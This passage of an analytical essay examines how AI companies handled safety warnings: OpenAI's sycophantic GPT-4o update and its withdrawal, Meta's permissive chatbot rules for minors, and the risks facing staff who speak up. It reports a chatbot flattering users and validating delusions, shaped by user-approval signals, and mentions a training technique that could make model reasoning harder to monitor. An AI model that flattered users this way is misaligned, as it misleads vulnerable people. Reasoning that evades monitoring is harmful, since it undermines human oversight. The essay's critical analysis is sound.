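| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Among the best candidates | Hardly, since they looked for other dangers |
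| Trial on a small share of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between two answers, usage | Users liked it and returned more often | No, since flattery tends to raise these figures |
| Expert testers | Behaviour in conversation | Something felt off | Yes |

According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But a member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

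Both versions could be true if the testers' formal verdict didn't include the Slack discussion. In that case, a fairly precise warning about flattery had become a vague remark about tone by the time anyone made a decision, much as the invented researcher's twenty reruns were reduced to one sentence. OpenAI also has a reason to remember the warning as vague, because overruling a vague warning is easier to excuse.

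In March, Altman and other leaders had also received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Some staff had warned that relying too much on user signals could make a model unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. But these warnings concerned earlier versions and the general method, so someone deciding about HH could have thought them irrelevant.

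### Why the figures prevailed

OpenAI says it had to choose whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and now calls this "the wrong call". Neither account identifies who made the final decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

The testers' impression was the only relevant evidence about flattery, the issue that mattered. The automated tests barely measured flattery, and the user trial probably counted it in HH's favour. Both results went against the testers' impression, which their colleagues seem to have treated as the weakest of the three.

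The testers' doubts also carried little weight under OpenAI's procedure. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas a sycophantic chatbot can harm someone who asks an innocent question. The company did test for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a release. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle.

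OpenAI's lack of a launch test for sycophancy is harder to explain. Its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, already stated that the assistant is there to help the user, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time" (quoted in Fortune). A researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was working on sycophancy tests and had staff studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of this was yet part of the launch process. As with the monitors that did not run on the cybersecurity tests of 2026, the company knew of the problem but had not yet applied what it knew.

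### The withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious effects than flattery, including "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

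By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was a fast response for a product with 500 million weekly users, a figure given in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the episode.

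However, the version OpenAI restored, GG, had a similar fault. It dated from late March, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would lose gains in maths, science and coding. GG may well have been more balanced than HH, as the company said, but by then OpenAI knew about the flattery and still accepted some of it to keep improvements it could measure.

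The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was online for only a few days, so it cannot account for all of these cases. OpenAI and others say it is unclear how far chatbots cause such crises.

### Are user data better evidence than testers' impressions?

There is a reasonable case for the launch. A trial includes far more people than a team of testers does, and those people use the product for their own purposes. The testers had professional tastes and had spent years shaping the chatbot's voice, so they might have disliked any change to it. If a vague feeling could stop a release, a company would hold back many good updates. People also liked GPT-4o, and when OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, users protested that they had lost a friend.

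The trial's size helps less than it seems to, because a larger sample reduces random error but not a bias that everyone in it shares. If n people each estimate how good an update is for users, the expected squared error of their average is b² + s²/n, where b is their shared bias and s is the spread of their individual estimates. In an invented example, 100,000 users have a spread of 1 and a bias of 0.3 because flattery pleases them. Their expected squared error is about 0.09, nearly all of it from the bias, so adding another million users would barely change it. Five testers with a spread of 0.5 and no bias have an expected squared error of 0.05. If the testers shared a bias of 0.2, perhaps from a dislike of warmth, their error would also be 0.09. The argument therefore depends on which group is more biased about the behaviour being judged, and for flattery that is probably the users.

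The trial was also badly suited to finding rare but serious harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial group of 100,000, that would be about 70 people. If an update raised the number by a tenth, to 77, nobody would notice the extra seven, because the difference between two groups of this size would vary by about 12 from chance alone. Each group would need about 1.2 million people for the effect to reach even twice the chance variation. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress.

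Some of those people would even have improved the usage figures. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a remark that Longreads (2025) reprinted, said that to a corporation a person slowly going insane "looks like an additional monthly user". OpenAI had some evidence for this worry from its own research with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In autumn 2024 they surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or troubled people may turn to a chatbot more often, but it does make daily use a poor measure of benefit.

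Those who favour relying on user data could reply that adults are entitled to a warm chatbot if they want one. Some OpenAI employees made a similar argument in 2020 about Replika, an app for creating AI companions. The argument works for tone, but less well for advice. Someone who asks whether a business idea is good presumably wants to know the answer, and their preference for an encouraging reply doesn't show that they would choose to be misled.

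The objection is right that users exposed the problem much faster than OpenAI's staff had. But they did it by posting examples and explaining what was wrong with them, whereas the trial had measured their opinions only by clicks and return visits. The complaints were hardly a fair sample, since they came from the most vocal users, but they were useful because anyone could check the examples.

OpenAI could have done the same with its testers' doubts. It describes a choice between launching the update and withholding it, but it could have delayed for a few days, shown both versions some bad business plans and rash decisions, and compared their answers. The testers' impression was too vague to justify a permanent veto, but it was enough to justify a short delay for this test. Neither account mentions a deadline that would have made such a delay a serious problem.

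### The multitask problem

Economists have a general explanation for why organisations neglect work such as testing for sycophancy. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts, only some of which are easy to measure. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to drop whatever the tests don't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The paper argues that a bonus affects which tasks people focus on as well as how hard they work, so its effect depends on what else the job involves.

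Suppose an engineer has ten hours to divide between speed, x, and checking, y, and the result is worth √(xy). Because the two are multiplied, fast work that nobody checks is worth nothing. An even split gives √(5 × 5) = 5. If the company then offers a bonus for speed alone, and the engineer spends nine hours on speed and one on checking, the value falls to √(9 × 1) = 3.

Measured output has risen by 80% while the value of the work has fallen by 40%, so a manager who sees only x will think the bonus has succeeded. Overtime is an inefficient way to restore the lost value, because with one hour of checking it would take 25 hours spent on speed to bring the value back to 5.

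The theory predicts a more extreme result than the example, in which the engineer still does an hour of checking out of conscience or habit. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an hour of work takes the same effort on any task, so someone with a bonus for only one task spends all their time on it. They prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the measured task is valuable and the worker doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks, which seems reasonable for most researchers and engineers.

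Paying for checking as well is difficult because checking is hard to measure. A bonus for it depends partly on luck, and most people dislike that risk in their pay. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmstrom's Nobel lecture (2018), gives the best bonus rate for a single task as 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the measure, and c″ is how steeply the cost of extra effort rises. With no noise the rate is 1, so the worker receives the full value of any extra output. If rσ²c″ is 4, the rate falls to 0.2. When speed and checking compete for the same hours, the two rates have to match or the worker will abandon the task that pays less. A weak bonus for checking therefore requires a weak bonus for speed, even if the company can measure speed perfectly.

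Holmstrom thinks this problem probably contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP's exploration arm was under pressure to produce measurable results, and a short delay in repairing a backup system can seem to carry almost no risk.

Usage was easy to count at OpenAI, but rewards based on usage would not have encouraged anyone to build a test for flattery. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory explains the missing test better than it explains the launch, because it describes a worker dividing hours between tasks, whereas the people who approved HH were weighing evidence they already had. The theory was written about pay, so applying it here also means counting praise and attention as rewards.

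A variant described in Holmstrom's lecture fits the training of GPT-4o more closely. In it, a single measure rises with both useful work and manipulation, and the more strongly the employer rewards that measure, the more manipulation the employer gets. A thumbs-up likewise rewards flattering answers as well as helpful ones. Holmstrom notes that workers may feel a moral dislike of manipulation, which would restrain them somewhat. In training, the restraint has to come from the other reward signals, and OpenAI had weakened the main one.

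Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. OpenAI had partly done this by having the Model Behavior team handle tone while others worked on usage and ability. The team noticed the problem, but the arrangement failed at the next step, when somebody had to combine the team's judgement with the figures and the team could not block the release.

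### Growth targets, bonuses and promotion

In early 2023, Turley told the Times, OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. He recalled that the decision was controversial because researchers asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important metric. Staff could see GPT-4o's contribution to daily user numbers on internal dashboards, and the Journal reported that the company touted the figures in Slack and at town-hall meetings.

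In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the memo he linked to set an explicit goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also missed a target of a billion weekly users by then. A spokesperson told the Times that the company looks at whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That reasoning holds for many products, but it is less convincing for ChatGPT, which had just attracted people by flattering them.

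Neither newspaper reports whether anyone's bonus or promotion depended on these figures. There is good evidence that OpenAI set growth targets and celebrated growth, but not that it paid individuals for growth, though staff with shares benefit from a higher valuation. Targets can still influence people without a bonus attached, because an engineer who hears in a company meeting that daily users are up will have a fair idea of what the leadership values.

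Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, earned $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, according to Stanciuc's (2026) report on the company's filing for its stock market listing, *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*. The board promised further shares to him and to the president, Daniela Amodei, some dependent on their staying with the company and others on the listing. Stanciuc mentions no condition related to safety, though a news summary of a long filing could easily omit one. Investors can also set targets for a whole company. Google may tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

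In December 2025, dozens of US Attorneys General (2025) asked 13 AI companies to change such incentives. Their letter, which has no legal force, called for companies to separate "revenue optimization" from decisions about model safety, and to tie safety outcomes to the performance metrics of employees and leaders, "instead of just user growth or revenue". The multitask theory supports the first request more clearly than the second. If the people who decide on safety have no growth targets, they lose less by working carefully, and this change requires no measure of safety. A bonus for safety outcomes requires such a measure, and if it is the number of known incidents, staff can improve it by looking less hard for incidents.

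### Whether the changes held

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and give direct feedback, and to publish known limitations even for small updates. Most importantly, it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, on testers' judgement if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, testers' doubts about the April update could have stopped its launch.

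GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health issues, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. In October, the company said it had cut by 65% the rate of responses that fell short of its mental health guidelines.

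OpenAI soon came under commercial pressure to make its safer chatbot more appealing. After users complained that GPT-5 was cold, Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. When Turley declared his Code Orange in October, he told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. In December Altman declared a "code red" and wrote that the first priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals", the same kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. He wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard on which people choose between two models' answers. According to the Journal, Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of relying on user signals. A spokeswoman said OpenAI carefully balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

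That month executives also overruled some employees who wanted to delay another model, GPT-5.2. The employees reportedly wanted more time to improve the model. Nobody has said they were worried about safety or flattery, so the similarity to the April release may be only superficial.

GPT-5.2 had extra guardrails to detect possible health concerns and to discourage the attachments that some people had formed with GPT-4o, which suggests that OpenAI had not simply gone back to giving users whatever they liked. GPT-4o's remaining fans disliked GPT-5.2 because of these guardrails. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or roughly 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o each day (Fortune, 2026), so the company lost little by disappointing them.

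A version that users clearly preferred but OpenAI's testers objected to would be a harder test of the 2025 promise. The Times and the Journal describe no case of OpenAI holding back such a version, although a company would have little reason to publicise an update it never released.

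## Meta's chatbot rules for minors: staff objections and executives' decisions

Safety staff at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, put precise objections in writing, whereas OpenAI's testers had only a vague sense that something was wrong before the GPT-4o update. In early 2024 Meta released AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. Staff objected to romantic scenarios involving minors, whether as users or as characters. Internal messages suggest that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, heard a proposal for limits on the companions and asked for looser ones.

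Meta has confirmed that its written chatbot rules are genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, accuses New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, of quoting the messages selectively. But Stone relies on some of them himself, so their authenticity doesn't seem to be in dispute. Torrez's claims about what they prove about Zuckerberg are allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

### The rules and who approved them

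In August 2025 the news agency Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The standards were more than 200 pages long and set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* reprints the Reuters article.

Meta's chatbot standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In one example, a chatbot could praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, though the standards did not allow it to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the standards document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

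After Reuters sent questions about the rules, Meta removed the passages that let chatbots flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. He also said that Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about, and the company declined to share the new version of the rules.

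The rule seems unlikely to have been a drafting slip. It came with examples and an age limit, so somebody had thought about what to allow. But the people who approved the document may have missed the passage or misunderstood what their approval covered. Senator Markey, in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, called the rule's inclusion "inexplicable", though the way large organisations approve documents at least partly explains it.

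### How several departments can approve a rule nobody would defend

Meta hasn't said what it asked each department to check. Typically, lawyers would check whether a rule breaks the law, policy staff would consider how legislators might react, and engineers would check whether contractors could apply it consistently. A rule could pass all these checks without anyone asking whether a chatbot should flirt with a child.

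The law on AI-generated content was also unsettled. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Reuters that the legal questions had not been answered yet, but that producing troubling material is morally different from letting a user post it. A lawyer could honestly have reported that no law clearly forbade the passage, and a colleague could have taken this as approval of its content.

The chief ethicist's approval is harder to explain, since judging the whole document was presumably that person's job. But reviewers may read less closely when they know others are reading too. To use invented figures, suppose a sole reviewer would catch a bad passage 60% of the time, while each of four reviewers, trusting the other three, would catch it only 20% of the time. Together the four would catch it 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). In that case, four approvals would provide no more protection than one, while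 making the document look much safer.

The standards also came with a caveat that they did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" answers. A reviewer could have approved them as a bare minimum and assumed someone else would set a higher standard for children.

Making one person responsible for the whole document, as OpenAI's framework does for launches, would address this problem. The other departments would still need to review the text, because one person working to a deadline might miss problems that a lawyer or child-safety specialist would notice.

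Spreading approval across many people might explain how one passage stayed in the rules, but not why Meta was building romantic companions that teenagers could use. The messages from 2024 are relevant to that decision.

### What the 2024 messages record

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on its platforms and obtained internal emails and messages through discovery, the pre-trial exchange of evidence. Some of these became public on 26 January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) gives the fullest account of them.

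In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic AI characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, warned in an email that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions, asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that, and predicted a public backlash.

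In February an employee, whose name is redacted in the filing, reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block sexually explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. According to a summary of a 20 February meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations. In March two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls and that colleagues were working on romantic chatbots that minors could use.

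The table compares these positions with what a New Mexico judge ordered in August 2026.

| Issue | Staff's position in the messages | Position attributed to Zuckerberg | Judge's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' romantic chats with under-18 characters | Block them | Block them | Meta must prevent them |
| Explicit chats with minors | Clegg thought sexualised companions unwise | Block them for at least younger teenagers | Meta must prevent them for all under-18s |
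| Romantic but not explicit chats with minors | Some staff objected to romantic companions in general | None recorded | Meta must prevent them for all under-18s |
| A way for parents to turn the chatbots off | Some staff "pushed hard" for it | Rejected, according to employees | The chatbot orders do not include it |
| Sexual chats for adults | Some staff objected to sexual companions in general | Allow racier conversations | Allowed, unless they simulate or discuss such contact with a minor |

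### How strong is the evidence about Zuckerberg?

According to Reuters, the documents cited in the filing include no message or memo written by Zuckerberg. The meeting summary is the best evidence against him, because "less restrictive than proposed" implies that he had heard a stricter proposal. However, the published extracts don't include that proposal, and the only loosening they specify is for adults.

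The evidence that Zuckerberg rejected parental controls is weaker. One employee wrote that the managers in charge of generative AI had "pushed back stating Mark decision". The employee was reporting what the managers said, and managers sometimes attribute a decision to their boss to end an argument. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* states the rejection more firmly than this evidence allows.

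In the filing, the attorney general alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations and refused to set reasonable limits. Stone responds that the documents "clearly show" Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create under-18 characters for romance. Stone has a point about the characters, since Zuckerberg reportedly agreed with Sinha and Davis. But Stone's remarks, as quoted by Reuters, don't address parental controls or romantic conversations that stop short of explicit sex.

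The content standards allowed those milder conversations. A ban on explicit chats would not have ruled out the passage about "romantic or sensual" ones, so the passage may have followed from a decision by executives. This is a guess, because no published document connects the February meeting to the wording of the standards.

Zuckerberg's reported instructions did not fully work either. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal found overtly sexualised underage characters on Meta's platforms, and chatbots that engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages. If the February message is accurate, he had wanted to block much of this more than a year earlier. Executives' instructions can fail to reach the staff who must carry them out, just as staff warnings can fail to reach executives. Meta evidently did not check well enough whether its chatbots followed Zuckerberg's instructions.

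### What the courts have decided

New Mexico's case went to trial in February 2026. In March a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. The jury considered whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms, not who had made the decisions about chatbots.

On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on the rest of the case without a jury. He found that Facebook and Instagram had contributed substantially to a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) deals with chatbots in only four of its 201 paragraphs.

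In those paragraphs Biedscheid observed that Meta spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get round its safety tools, then expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as intended. He found harmful use of the chatbots "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". This makes it harder for Meta to argue that it lacked the information to foresee the problem. The judge discussed sexualised chats as misuse by users, although Meta's own standards had once classed some romantic chats with children as acceptable. He made no finding about who approved the standards or what Zuckerberg decided.

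The chatbot restrictions apply only in New Mexico and depend on Meta knowing which users are under 18. Biedscheid concluded that federal privacy law limited the age checks he could order. His restrictions last five years, but time spent on an appeal doesn't count if Meta posts a bond. Meta said in August that it would appeal, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). KANW (2026), a New Mexico radio station, reported that Torrez expected the process to take "months, if not years".

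Two larger sums from the same year arose from disputes that were not about the chatbot rules. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay 47 states and several territories up to $17.1 billion. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) explains that the states accused Meta of designing addictive features and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. A group of 29 states had sued in 2023, before Meta released its companions. The main changes described in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) are limits on late-night access and daily use, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026).

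### When the decider already knows

If the state's account is right, a better channel for warnings would have changed little at Meta, just as it would have changed little at OpenAI, where executives answered employees' emails about monitoring. A warning can change a decision only if the decision-makers give enough weight to the harm it describes.

Suppose a decision-maker adds a safeguard when w × p × H > C, where p is the probability of harm, H is the size of the harm, C is the loss of users or freedom the safeguard would cause, and w is the weight the decision-maker gives to the harm. Say H is 10 and C is 4. A safety officer with a w of 1 would add the safeguard once p exceeded 0.4. An executive with a w of 0.5 would add it only once p exceeded 0.8, so strong evidence could still persuade them. If the executive's w were 0.3, the threshold would be 1.33, and since a probability can't exceed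 1, no report could change their decision.

A low w can come from motives other than greed. According to the February summary, Zuckerberg wanted to frame the policy around "choice and non-censorship". That is a respectable reason to let adults write what they like with a chatbot, but a poor reason to refuse parental controls, because a way to turn the chatbots off would have given parents more choice. The published messages don't give Zuckerberg's reasons for refusing the controls, if the decision was his. He may have thought that teenagers deserved privacy from their parents, or that the controls would take too long to build.

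The evidence of a commercial motive is weaker. A news excerpt in *Today's Articles (19/8/2025)*, a personal blog post (kermit, 2025), cites two unnamed people who said Zuckerberg had scolded managers for moving too cautiously on the companions and had complained that safety restrictions made chatbots boring.

Meta's later behaviour also suggests that a lack of information doesn't fully explain its decisions. After the Journal's article in April 2025, the company's leaders knew, if they hadn't before, that chatbots were engaging in sexual roleplay with minors. Yet the passages on romance with children stayed in the standards until Reuters asked about them in August. Senator Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, complained that Meta retracted them only once they became public. Perhaps no senior executive had read the passages before then,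 in which case the reporters' questions supplied missing information. But Meta already had the document, and publicity also made it much more damaging to keep the rules.

As the pressure continued, Meta also blocked its chatbots from having romantic conversations with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). In January 2026, weeks before the New Mexico trial, it suspended teenagers' access to the companions until it had built a new version.

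Penalties could have a similar effect, because they increase the company's losses when harm occurs. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said the $17.1 billion settlement proved that "the prospect of paying real money works". The New Mexico case, which unlike the settlement covers chatbots, produced two awards totalling $942 million. That is less than two days of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, and neither the jury nor the judge attributed a specific amount to the chatbots.

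The other remedy is to let someone else make or review the decision. That would be difficult at Meta because Zuckerberg is founder, chairman and chief executive, so a safety officer who disagrees with him has nobody more senior to appeal to.

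## What staff risk by speaking: exit contracts, dismissals and whistleblower law

When the chief executive overrules an employee, the employee can drop the matter, resign, or take it to a regulator, an outside expert or the press. Resigning or taking it outside may mean losing the job, any unvested shares (those not yet the employee's to keep), and the trust of colleagues in a field small enough that future employers will probably have heard the story. An employee who passes on confidential material may face a lawsuit, and one whose visa depends on the job may have to leave the country.

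Speaking up also often achieves little. OpenAI's executives read the emails about monitoring and went ahead with the tests, and Meta released its AI companions despite its safety staff's objections. A rational employee would speak only if q × V > r × L, where q is the chance that speaking changes the decision, V is what the change is worth to the employee, r is the chance of punishment and L is the loss it would bring. If L is $2 million and r is 10%, the expected loss is $200,000. If speaking has a 2% chance of working, the change has to be worth more than $10 million to the employee. Some people care that much about a possible catastrophe, but they bear the risk of punishment alone, even though nearly all of the benefit goes to strangers.

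A danger can be more likely to go unreported when more colleagues know about it, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n people know of a danger, each gains b if anyone reports it, and whoever reports it loses c. If everyone behaves alike, each stays silent with a probability s that makes reporting and silence equally attractive, which means b − c = b(1 − sⁿ⁻¹). When c is half of b, two colleagues each speak up half the time, and both stay silent 25% of the time. With ten colleagues, each speaks up only about 7% of the time, and all ten stay silent 46% of the time.

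The model assumes that colleagues can't coordinate, but in practice they can sign a petition together. In July 2026 nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies, 394 of them from OpenAI, signed one calling for slower and safer development. A company can hardly dismiss 394 people for signing. But a petition contains only what all its signatories are willing to publish, so it is a poor way to report a faulty test or a skipped safeguard.

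### Shares as an incentive

AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which usually vest over several years. An employee who leaves early loses the unvested part. Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because there is no public market, so former staff depend on sales that the company arranges. This gives the company some power over people after they leave.

Shares may also affect an employee's judgement long before they consider leaving. Someone with $2 million in shares loses $100,000 if a delayed launch cuts the company's value by 5%. A disaster would also reduce the value, which gives shareholders some reason to be careful. But their loss is capped, like the company's, and they may have sold their shares by then.

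### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in how OpenAI would handle very powerful AI, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million of vested shares at risk. Within days of the press coverage, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from the promise.

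Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI this power and carried his signature. Chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare, so his signature doesn't prove that he had read the relevant pages. An executive's signature is weak evidence that company leaders considered a document's contents, as was the departments' approval of Meta's chatbot rules.

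The threat could have kept former employees quiet even if OpenAI never took back any shares, because a company has no need to punish people who stay silent. The secrecy clause also meant that, before May 2024, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content with OpenAI's safety work or had signed the agreement.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

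1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding money or shares that people have earned.
2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. Allow staff to raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
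4. Don't retaliate against those who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI had largely conceded the first demand before the letter appeared. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide whether the other routes had failed, and those routes might have considered the concern fairly and rejected it. The signatories partly anticipated this objection by accepting that staff should first use an anonymous process once an adequate one existed. A company that wanted to keep its secrets therefore had a good reason to create that process, as the second demand asked.

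The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were still legal. Legislators in California and Washington have since tried to close that gap, but the dispute over three dismissals in 2026 involved conduct that neither of their main proposals covers well.

### The dismissals of October 2026

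Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that studied the Hugging Face intrusion at OpenAI's request. Balesni also worked on that investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and had coined "pacing" for the slowdown the July petition called for.

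OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI hasn't published its specific findings. The researchers say they heard the following reasons.

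| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property and removed sensitive details from what he sent |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked |

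Korbak added that OpenAI put nothing in writing. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI replied that each of them had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluator. This implies that their contact with METR was part of the complaint, although OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. METR declined to comment.

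### The researchers' letter

On 8 October the three published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They were bypassing the managers who had dismissed them and appealing to the people who are supposed to oversee safety at OpenAI.

Korbak and colleagues deny leaking information for a 1 September news article about Astra, a family of OpenAI models. The article reported that a new technique might make the models' reasoning harder to monitor. The researchers say the article damaged their efforts to get several companies to agree limits on such techniques. They also mention rumours about a board-level memo that someone had shared, and say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to respond.

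On the contact with outsiders, they write that nobody had handled an investigation like this before and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work. Korbak tried to follow the rules "as they then stood". Balesni was discussing his cross-company work with board members and top executives, and understood that senior people supported it. Wang says she opened one sensitive email by accident, because the two inboxes appeared as one, and told the executive within minutes.

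The letter ends with three recommendations. OpenAI should keep its September promise to give outside evaluators lasting access close to an employee's, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. It should not develop models that are harder to monitor than today's while it still relies on monitoring for safety. It should also reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and explain clearly how they may work with external safety organisations.

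OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. It gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with them and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

### Breach or pretext?

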